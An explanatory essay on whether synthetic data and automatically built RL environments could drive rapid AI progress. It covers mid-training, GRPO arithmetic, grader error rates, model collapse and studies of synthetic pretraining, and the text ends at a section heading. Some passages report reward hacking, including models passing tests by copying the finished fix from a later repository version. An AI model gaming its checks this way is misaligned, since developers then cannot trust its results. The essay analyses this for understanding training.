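# Synthetic data, automatically built training environments and the case for rapid AI progress without new breakthroughs

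## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from training. A computer adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the model's output resembles its training text or scores well on problems. Models have improved because developers used more computing power, found better training methods and collected better training material. Some developers and forecasters think better material alone could now drive rapid progress. Laboratories already know how to train models by having them practise on problems that a program can check. On this view, laboratories don't yet have enough good problems, but models are becoming able to write them. Better problems would produce better models, which would write even better problems, and nobody would need to invent a new kind of model or training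 method.

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote or transformed, such as exercises it made from a textbook chapter, rather than data taken directly from people. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error from scores on its attempts. An RL environment is the software setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a working copy of a website.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a critic of the case for a sudden jump in capabilities, but he has written one of its clearest versions. His *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) describes an argument he kept hearing, that AI companies had scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) with very poor environments because they could not find enough decent ones quickly, so capabilities would leap once they got good ones. *Sweatshop data is over*, by the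 startup Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the answer, is more sympathetic. It points out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, used more training compute than the language model GPT-3, yet could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. Mechanize expects larger models to be limited in a similar way if laboratories neglect their training environments.

### From predicting text to fixing a bug

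Suppose a developer wants a model that can repair software. A calendar program has a bug that makes events that run past midnight appear on the wrong day, and this causes one of the program's automatic tests to fail.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of its weights. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI published them in full for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger version used 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks. At this point a model has been trained on a lot of code and can continue a date function plausibly, but it has had little practice at opening files, running tests and trying again.

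Mid-training comes between this general stage and the final tuning. Developers switch to selected or synthetic data that teaches particular skills, and they shrink each weight adjustment towards zero, which *ReMiT* (2026) credits with consolidating what the model has learned. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies a working one. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens per run, under 2 per cent of the pretraining volume, and the team deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. For the calendar bug, useful material would include trajectories from earlier models. A trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, actions, tool results and outcome from one attempt at a task.

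This short stage seems to matter a good deal for the training that follows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on hard, unfamiliar tasks with the same compute.

The last stage, post-training, usually begins with imitation of good answers and then moves to RL. In RL, the model gets the calendar program itself, in an environment that holds the files, an operating system and the tools for editing and running code. A task in that environment pairs an instruction, such as making the failing test pass without breaking the others, with a grader, which is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the research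 group Epoch AI, and their first example of such a task is fixing bugs in a repository.

The model makes many separate attempts at the task. Each attempt is called a rollout and produces a trajectory. In one rollout, the model finds the date function, corrects it and reruns the tests. In another, it edits the wrong file and stops. The grader gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. The model's pass rate on the task is the share of attempts that pass.

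Those scores then have to become changes in the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares attempts at the same task with one another and gives each an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If 4 of the 16 pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each failing attempt −0.58. The update uses these numbers to make the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that skipped imitation, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing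 from the task. Laboratories therefore need tasks that the model passes only some of the time, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check to score a model's results. A model can get a high score without doing what the task's author intended, which is called reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that pass the test by copying the finished fix from a later version of the repository. DeepSeek did not use models to judge answers to its reasoning problems because it had found such judges vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

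Even when a model passes without cheating, it may be unclear what it has learned. Practice on the calendar bug might help with other date bugs, with debugging in general, or with catching errors in a spreadsheet. Transfer is improvement on tasks unlike those the model trained on, and RL on narrow tasks is far more useful if it produces a lot of transfer.

RLVR became prominent with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, while o1 averaged 74 per cent on a single try. It also reports that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI added more RL and more thinking time. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and the company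 concluded that the key was "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier" and enough compute. Progress in software engineering was slower at first. Running the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale RL on it, and R1 was only modestly better at it than its predecessor. Laboratories have since moved from mathematics and contest programming to larger coding jobs, and then to office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records.

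### What would count as a breakthrough

In this claim, a research breakthrough means a new training method or a new architecture (the design of the model itself). One example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models. Running more rollouts, writing more tasks, tightening graders and cleaning data don't count, because they apply known methods at greater scale or quality.

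By that standard, the field has made a lot of progress with few breakthroughs. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes the history of language models since GPT-2 as one of training objectives, data and scale, in which architecture "has mostly taken a back seat". In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) points out that RL practitioners still use variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from around 2016. GRPO, for example, is a simplified PPO. Vinitsky thinks better algorithms may well exist but that the field has no agreed way to recognise them, so PPO's continued use doesn't prove that algorithms no longer matter.

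The line between the categories is blurred. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that RL on language models began to work partly because algorithms improved and partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed occasionally, which gave RL something to reinforce. He counts the improvement in pretrained models as a breakthrough in data. Epoch AI groups algorithms and data together as "software progress" because both reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. And if someone found a reliable way for models to generate excellent environments by the million, it would be odd not to call that a breakthrough. It is probably more useful to ask whether a forecast relies on things laboratories can already do, if they spend enough, or on something they would first have to discover.

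### Three versions of the claim

A person who expects synthetic data and generated environments to bring rapid progress could mean any of the following:

1. These methods will sustain the present rate of progress.
2. They will push progress above trend.
3. They will do so within a year or two.

Above-trend progress is improvement faster than an extrapolation of the recent rate, so progress can be fast without being above trend. In 2025, Greenblatt expected roughly on-trend progress, and his extrapolation still had AI systems completing half of all month-long, easily checked software tasks within three years. He expected better environments to supply a substantial part of that progress, but denied that they would cause a jump above the trend, arguing that steady improvement in environments is already part of it.

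A laboratory that trains a model on generated environments and gains ten points on a benchmark has shown that the method works, but not that progress will speed up. To show that, it would also need to know how much training on such environments contributed to the previous year's gains.

The stronger versions of the claim have some precedent. Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in the trend in about twenty years: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and, more tentatively, the scaling up of generative pretraining from GPT-1 onwards. Scale was central to both, so known methods could produce another break. But two in twenty years is a low base rate for forecasting one in the next year or two.

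The strongest version, a jump within a year or two, needs all of these premises:

- Good environments are scarce now. Barber and Denain describe their creation as a key bottleneck. If laboratories already had plenty, more would add little.
- AI can make them cheaply, and well enough to be worth training on. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt notes that it is not very easy to verify whether an environment is reasonable, and that nobody is sure how much harm a large share of flawed ones would do.
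- Training on them transfers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel complained in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories were trying to "bake in" skills such as using a browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. Millidge, speaking in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), could imagine AI that excels at whatever people put into an environment and disappoints elsewhere. He thought it unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent.
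- Returns do not fade fast. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) lists as an open question whether RL mainly draws out abilities that the pretrained model already had. If so, the gains might cap out soon.
- The gain is not already part of the trend.

If the strongest version's five premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be about a third. They are not independent, since a more capable model would probably make several of them true together, but the arithmetic gives a sense of how demanding the strongest version is. The weakest version requires much less. The present rate of progress could continue even if environments stayed expensive, provided budgets kept growing, and it could do so without gains beyond those already included in the trend.

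### How to measure a trend

Any statement about above-trend progress needs a trend to compare with, and three yardsticks recur in the debate.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors first do most of the tasks, and their times serve as the measure of difficulty. The model then attempts more than a hundred software tasks, and METR fits a curve of its success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It is not how long a model works on its own, and it does not mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two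 hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

The measure is less reliable for long horizons because METR has few tasks hard enough to test them, and it calls results above 16 hours unreliable with the current set. METR (2026) reports that error bars have historically run to a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Analysis choices also matter more for long horizons. Fixing one statistical mistake cut some recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR's tasks are also self-contained and mostly scored automatically, like the tasks in RLVR, so a longer horizon is good evidence of progress on checkable software work but weaker evidence of transfer to anything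 else.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that took the same ones, and a model gets a higher index for doing well on the harder benchmarks. An index value is hard to interpret by itself, so Epoch AI also converts it into the score a model at that level should get on each benchmark. The index can still measure progress after individual tests have become too easy, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of its uses. But flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. If laboratories build training environments that resemble the benchmarks, the index will rise faster than general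 ability.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods and data. If cleaner data lets a laboratory reach with 10 units of compute a level that used to take 30, its effective compute is 30. Because the measure combines hardware, algorithms and data, a rise in it does not show which of them improved. Synthetic data makes effective compute harder to measure, because a small model trained on a large model's output benefits from the large model's compute, which is not counted as its own. Epoch AI says existing estimates of efficiency gains mostly reflect pretraining, since companies publish so little about the compute they use for post-training, the stage in which RL environments are mostly used.

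## How models produce training data for other models

A laboratory may have a model write training data because good human text is running short, or because it wants to teach a model something people rarely write down, such as the false starts and retries of debugging. The methods differ mainly in where the useful information comes from, which can be an existing document that the model rewrites, a stronger model, or a grader that separates a model's good attempts from its bad ones.

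### Rewriting existing text

In the simplest method, developers give a model a web page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into a list of questions and answers, and add the result to the training set. In an example from *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a model rewords a sentence about California's electricity generation in 2019 (about 285 terawatt-hours, nearly a fifth of it from solar power) without changing the state, year or figures.

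Rewriting helps even though it adds no new facts, because a model learns little from seeing a fact once, and repeating the same page brings diminishing returns. Tramel, who researches synthetic data at the chip company NVIDIA, points to the Chinese model Kimi K2, whose developers found that training on ten rewrites once each worked at least as well as training on one rewrite ten times.

When a model rewrites text for training, the quality of the result depends a good deal on the instruction it is given. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions, rewriting models and source texts using over a trillion generated tokens. Training on plain paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia worked slightly worse than training on good web text. Pages turned into maths problems with worked solutions, tables, FAQs or tutorials worked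 better than good web text, perhaps because these formats spell out steps and relations that ordinary prose leaves implicit.

The size of the rewriting model matters much less. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters (another word for weights) produced data about as useful as one with 27 billion. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found that larger models helped up to around 8 billion parameters, but saw no further benefit at 70 billion. This makes sense if the source page supplies the facts and the model only has to rearrange them.

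Variety in synthetic data seems to matter more than how closely each output follows instructions. In an audit of maths rewrites by Niklaus and colleagues, Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still performed better. Qwen 3's outputs followed a template, and in a larger sample 7,619 of 10,000 began with "Problem:".

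An older approach was to write new material from scratch. Microsoft's Phi models, which began in 2023, relied heavily on synthetic textbooks. Tramel argues that this is hard to scale because nobody can list everything a model should know, and notes that later Phi models went back to mixing in web text. Phi-4, from 2024, used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, whereas Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA dataset built by rewriting web pages, has 1.9 trillion.

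### A stronger model teaches a weaker one

In distillation, developers ask a strong model (the teacher) questions, collect its reasoning and answers, and train a weaker model (the student) to imitate them. The student gets worked examples that it could not have produced itself. The teacher can also demonstrate skills that are rarely written out on the web.

*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese company Beike, describes a pipeline in which models produce training data for tool use. A language model reads the documentation of 19,036 software tools and writes tasks that need several of them in sequence. An agent then attempts the tasks, which produces trajectories. When a real tool is not available to run, an emulator generates a plausible response, and it is set to fail 20 per cent of the time so that the data includes recovery from errors. The pipeline scores each trajectory on seven measures and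 averages them. One measure is the share of tool calls that return a valid response, which can be counted. The others are judgements, such as whether the plan made sense or a call was redundant, and their accuracy limits the quality of the data.

In distillation, the student model also learns the teacher's mistakes. Distillation can spread abilities to cheaper models, but it can't by itself extend what the best model can do, because that model has no stronger teacher. To improve the best model, developers need a way to get better output from it than it usually produces.

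### Keeping the attempts that pass a check

One way to produce training data is to let a model try many times and keep only its successes. The standard reference is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the "Self-Taught Reasoner" built at Stanford and Google. The researchers started with a large set of questions that had known answers but no reasoning, plus about ten examples of reasoning to show the format. The model wrote out reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers discarded attempts with wrong answers, trained the model on the rest, and had the improved model attempt the questions again. In each round they restarted training from the original model to avoid overfitting.

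The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. On a test of common-sense questions it scored 72.5 per cent, against 73.0 per cent for a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. On addition, it started below 1 per cent for two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5 per cent overall on sums of up to five digits.

Zelikman and colleagues also found that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because a question it never gets right adds nothing to the training set. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on that reasoning as if it had been produced without the hint. This speeds up learning, but it also weakens the filter, because a model that has been given the answer can reach it by bad reasoning. Even without hints, the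 filter checks only the final answer. The common-sense questions had five options each, so a blind guess would pass one time in five.

Training only on successes may also harm calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and describes it as often having this effect.

Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a basic reinforcement learning (RL) method that ignores failed attempts, whereas GRPO, the method in the previous section, also learns from them. Barber and Denain report that laboratories now combine the two approaches by reusing successful RL trajectories as examples in mid-training. This kind of imitation needs only one good trajectory, while RL needs several attempts with different scores. Imitation is therefore practical where good trajectories are easy to get but reliable graders are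 not. One founder told them that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation, because large-scale RL is hard to run and adding examples to a training mix is easy.

Including reasoning data in pretraining also seems to make later training work better. Tramel summarises an experiment in which reasoning data made up 20 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining. After the same later stages, including RL, that model scored 32.4 per cent on a competitive programming test, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model pretrained without reasoning data.

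### Turning long thinking into short thinking

Filtering also lets a laboratory convert thinking time into training data. A model usually does better when it reasons for longer or tries repeatedly, but this is expensive to do for every user. The laboratory can pay once and train the next model on the results:

1. The current model attempts each hard task many times, with plenty of room to reason.
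2. A grader discards the failures. Developers can also drop successes that wander, as *ASTRA* does when it marks down redundant tool calls.
3. The next model trains on the trajectories that remain.
4. That model solves more of these tasks at the first try and with less reasoning, so developers move on to tasks that the old model hardly ever solved.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, connects this to an older idea called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending extra thought to get a better answer than the model would normally give, and distillation means training a model to give that answer directly. Forethought thinks repeating these steps can keep improving models beyond the quality of the best human demonstrations, though more slowly.

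Suppose a model correctly fixes a difficult bug in 5 per cent of its attempts. If a developer samples 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. A perfect grader would identify the correct fixes, giving the developer training examples for about four out of five such bugs. If training on those examples raises the success rate to 30 per cent, the next model needs only about five attempts to have the same chance of a correct fix.

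### Why checking matters most on hard problems

Graders are rarely perfect. Suppose this one accepts every correct fix but also accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones, perhaps because the tests miss a case or the model has found a way to cheat. In 10,000 attempts at a 5 per cent success rate, the grader keeps 500 correct fixes and 190 wrong ones (2 per cent of 9,500), so about 72 per cent of the kept solutions are right. The general formula, where *p* is the model's true success rate and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, is:

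share of kept solutions that are right = p ÷ (p + f(1 − p))

With the same grader, the result depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| True success rate | Correct solutions kept, per 10,000 attempts | Wrong solutions kept | Share of kept solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

At a 1 per cent success rate, two thirds of the attempts the grader accepts are wrong, though the grader is no worse than before. Correct attempts have become rare, while the number of wrong attempts that the grader might accept has hardly changed. The developer may not notice, because the measured pass rate would be about 3 per cent, three times the true success rate.

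More sampling doesn't fix this. At a 1 per cent success rate, a laboratory with enough computers can make the roughly 163 attempts needed for the same 81 per cent chance of a correct solution, but the number of accepted mistakes grows in proportion to the number of attempts. For 72 per cent of accepted solutions to be correct again at this level of difficulty, the grader would have to accept only about 0.4 per cent of wrong answers, a fifth of the previous rate.

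A second check helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. Two independent graders that each let through 2 per cent of wrong answers would together let through 0.04 per cent, and about 96 per cent of the kept solutions would be correct even if only 1 per cent of attempts were correct. In practice, an incorrect fix that passes one set of tests is more likely to pass another, so the benefit would be smaller.

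Checking therefore limits synthetic data most on hard problems, where laboratories most want it. The limit is mild in areas with nearly perfect checks, such as formal mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a proof. It is tighter where a model has to judge the quality of a report or a research plan. Forecasts of rapid progress from synthetic data therefore depend partly on how well the data can be checked.

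### Model collapse and the reply to it

For a time, many people expected synthetic data to fail because training on model output would degrade the models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, reported that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. If each model trains on the output of the one before, rare words, facts and styles become rarer with every generation, because a model can't learn what its predecessor happened not to produce. The output becomes more uniform and eventually useless.

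Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data at each generation. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors on unseen stories rose steadily, and by the eighth generation a model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Errors stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and those from all earlier generations.

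They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. When new data replaces old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulates, the *i*-th generation adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², because each generation's data is a smaller share of the dataset. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however long the process runs. This bound depends on keeping the earlier data. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the total error still rises without limit, although slowly.

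The language models in these experiments were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a parallel test with images, errors still rose slowly when data accumulated. The reply nevertheless seems to apply to what laboratories do, since they keep their human text and filter what they add to it. Working at a much larger scale, Kang and colleagues later looked for signs of collapse after a single round of training on synthetic data. They found none when the synthetic data was rewritten web text, but they did find patterns that fit the theory when it was textbooks written from scratch.

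### What controlled studies of synthetic pretraining found

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of mixed web and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same error on unseen text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent.

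The five- to tenfold speed-up, which sounds as if it could cause a jump in capabilities, overstates the advantage of synthetic data. The web text used for comparison was unfiltered, whereas laboratories filter theirs heavily, and the calculation excluded the computing power needed to write the synthetic text.

Niklaus and colleagues used a harder comparison, a well-filtered web dataset called DCLM, which scored 13.77 on their average of 12 benchmarks. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and got these scores:

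| Rewriting format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Synthetic text alone always scores lower than the mixture, though the gap is tiny for maths problems. It still scores higher than the web pages it came from, which scored 11.82 alone. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the layout of test questions. The table format raised scores on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, while scores on everyday common-sense tests fell below those of DCLM. Mixing in ordinary web text reversed much of that drop.

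The largest of these experiments also gives the fairest account of costs. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charged each training run for the rewriting it used. Their estimate of total compute, in arithmetic operations, is:

total compute = 6ND + 4MRD

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model being trained, *D* the number of training tokens, *M* the number of parameters in the rewriting model and *R* the share of training tokens that are rewrites. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model produces 32 per cent of the training tokens for a 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting adds less than 2 per cent to the training compute. If the rewriting model is as large as the model being trained, the same share adds about 21 per cent.

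This is one reason why the best share of synthetic data rises with scale. Roberts and colleagues estimated it at under 10 per cent for their smallest budgets and 32 per cent for a budget about 3,000 times larger. When they trained four 22-billion-parameter models at the larger budget, the one with 32 per cent rewrites did best on general text. It needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on web text (fewer bits mean better prediction). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The best synthetic share was about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less when they started with the DCLM dataset.

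For maths and code, however, Roberts and colleagues found that training on rewrites alone worked best once the budget was large enough. They suggest that the rewriting model had trained on better maths and code than their web text contained, so it acted as a teacher, adding knowledge as well as rearranging pages. *Continually self-improving AI* draws the same contrast, noting that purely synthetic data typically comes out ahead in distillation research. Much of the disagreement between studies probably arises because purely synthetic data can do better when the model writing it adds knowledge missing from the source, but lags when the model has little to add.

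The boldest argument for training only on synthetic data fits this explanation. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes a training set of almost 80 billion tokens. Models that had learned from a frontier model how to write questions, reasoning and answers built the set from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on this set beat two models with the same design and compute that were trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. It led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions.

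But when Niklaus and colleagues tested an earlier release of the same dataset in their own set-up, it scored only 10.03, far behind DCLM. The two results are hard to compare, because DCLM is a stronger dataset than either of those PleIAs used for comparison and the tests used different formats. The dataset's coverage is also limited. The largest PleIAs model declined to answer 67 per cent of questions about subjects outside the source articles, compared with 7 per cent for a similar model trained on web text.

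Gains from synthetic data appear to persist as models grow, at least across the sizes covered by published research. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells this kind of work, reports that its data beat the strongest rival synthetic dataset by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters respectively. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that the advantage of its synthetic data survived later fine-tuning. It also reports that making the data took 27 per cent of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model but only 19 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and their developers publish little about their training data mixtures.

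The experiment most relevant to whether models can improve their successors did not rely on a stronger teacher. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text and trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on those tokens alone. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, used to teach the rewriter its task. They compared adding its rewrites with simply repeating the web text. Repetition alone started to make the model worse after about three passes. Adding rewrites gave better results at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, and the final models consistently outperformed the rewriters that had helped train them. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at the smallest budget to 71 per cent at the largest. So a model can help train a better one without a stronger teacher, although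 here it did so by getting more out of a fixed stock of human text.

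## How an environment teaches a model, and what a good one costs

Rewriting gets more use out of existing human-written text. In RL, developers supply only a task and a grader, and the model produces its own training material by attempting the task. The model learns from differences in the grader's scores across its attempts.

### What a group of attempts teaches

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), mainly to save memory and computing power. The older PPO algorithm trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will score, and credits the main model when an attempt beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and replaces its prediction with the average score of G attempts at the same task.

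When every score is 1 or 0, the earlier formula for an attempt's advantage depends only on *s*, the share of attempts that pass:

advantage of a pass = √((1 − s) ÷ s)

advantage of a failure = −√(s ÷ (1 − s))

If 32 of 64 attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +7.9 and the 63 failures get −0.13 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A lopsided group still teaches less overall. Ignoring the signs, the 64 advantages add up to 64 for an even split and about 16 for a single pass.

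Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A model that spends 100,000 tokens on a bug learns from one number, so a successful attempt reinforces its detours along with the edit that fixed the bug. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step, but that requires a grader that can judge steps.

When a group's attempts all pass or all fail, the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations therefore add a small constant to the standard deviation. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts, even though the laboratory has paid for all of them.

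How often this happens depends on the model's true pass rate, *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one failure is:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

DeepSeek made 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The chances for those two group sizes are:

| True pass rate | Useful groups, 16 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
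|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% or 95% | 56% | 96% |
| 2% or 98% | 28% | 73% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 2% | 6% |

A set of tasks also becomes less useful as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system, reports that the number of tasks the model always passes keeps growing during training, so each batch contains fewer tasks the model can learn from. Dynamic sampling addresses this by discarding tasks with all passes or all failures and drawing more until the batch is full. With this change, the system reached the same performance sooner.

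Dynamic sampling requires extra attempts, though. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports that when a model was trained with GRPO to rate image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (about 16 per cent) gave the model nothing to learn from. Dynamic sampling cut that number to zero and made the model slightly more accurate, but it needed 1.87 times as many attempts and about 40 per cent more training time. The team went back to plain GRPO because it lacked the resources for the extra training.

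A model needs far more attempts on hard tasks. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that a model with pass rate p needs, on average, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a pass and a failure. That is 3 attempts at a 50 per cent pass rate, 50 at 2 per cent and about 1,000 at 0.1 per cent.

Even then, the model may not learn what the developers hoped. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard tasks, dynamic sampling strengthens the training signal from failures more than the signal from successes. Most failures on a hard task occur in groups where every attempt failed, and the model learns nothing from them. Once the developers discard those groups, nearly all the remaining failures are in groups that also contain a rare success, so training teaches the model to avoid those wrong answers. This is less useful than learning to repeat the right one.

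### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

People who build environments use rules of thumb that fit this arithmetic fairly well. Several of the 18 people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With 64 attempts, a 3 per cent pass rate gives a useful group 86 per cent of the time. Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write and grade training tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he describes the ideal task as one that the model gets right once or twice in 16 tries.

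A task with a pass rate of zero may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such tasks are acceptable only if a person has solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks at 0, 5 and 30 per cent, since some of those at zero become learnable after more training. The same interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 per cent, probably because the model has little left to gain from it and the compute would be better used on a harder one. The formula doesn't explain this cut-off, since almost every group at 70 per cent is still useful.

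Easy tasks prepare a model for hard ones much better if the tasks share skills. Suppose a hard task requires a model to find the right file, understand an unfamiliar library and write a correct fix, and the model does each correctly 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it passes once in 1,000 attempts, and a group of 64 attempts is useful only 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose easier tasks train each skill separately and raise its success rate to 30 per cent. The pass rate on the hard task rises to 2.7 per cent and the chance of a useful group to 83 per cent, although the model has never practised the hard task itself. Unrelated puzzles would not help in this way, which is probably why one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should "leverage common skills".

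Tasks need variety too. A developer can turn one template into thousands of tasks by changing names and numbers, but a model that learns the template soon passes them all and learns nothing more from them. The tasks also need to resemble the work people want done. Foody divides an environment into a world of documents and messages, a set of applications, and the tasks. For a legal environment, he said, lawyers from large firms outline a case based on a real project, including its emails and files. Models help to write those documents, and Mercor loads them into a copy of Google Workspace. In one task, the model has to work out a company's maximum liability under a particular statute, and its answer is scored against a lawyer's list of criteria.

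Poor copies of real software are common. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". A model trained on such a site may learn to work around bugs that the real site doesn't have.

### When the grader is wrong

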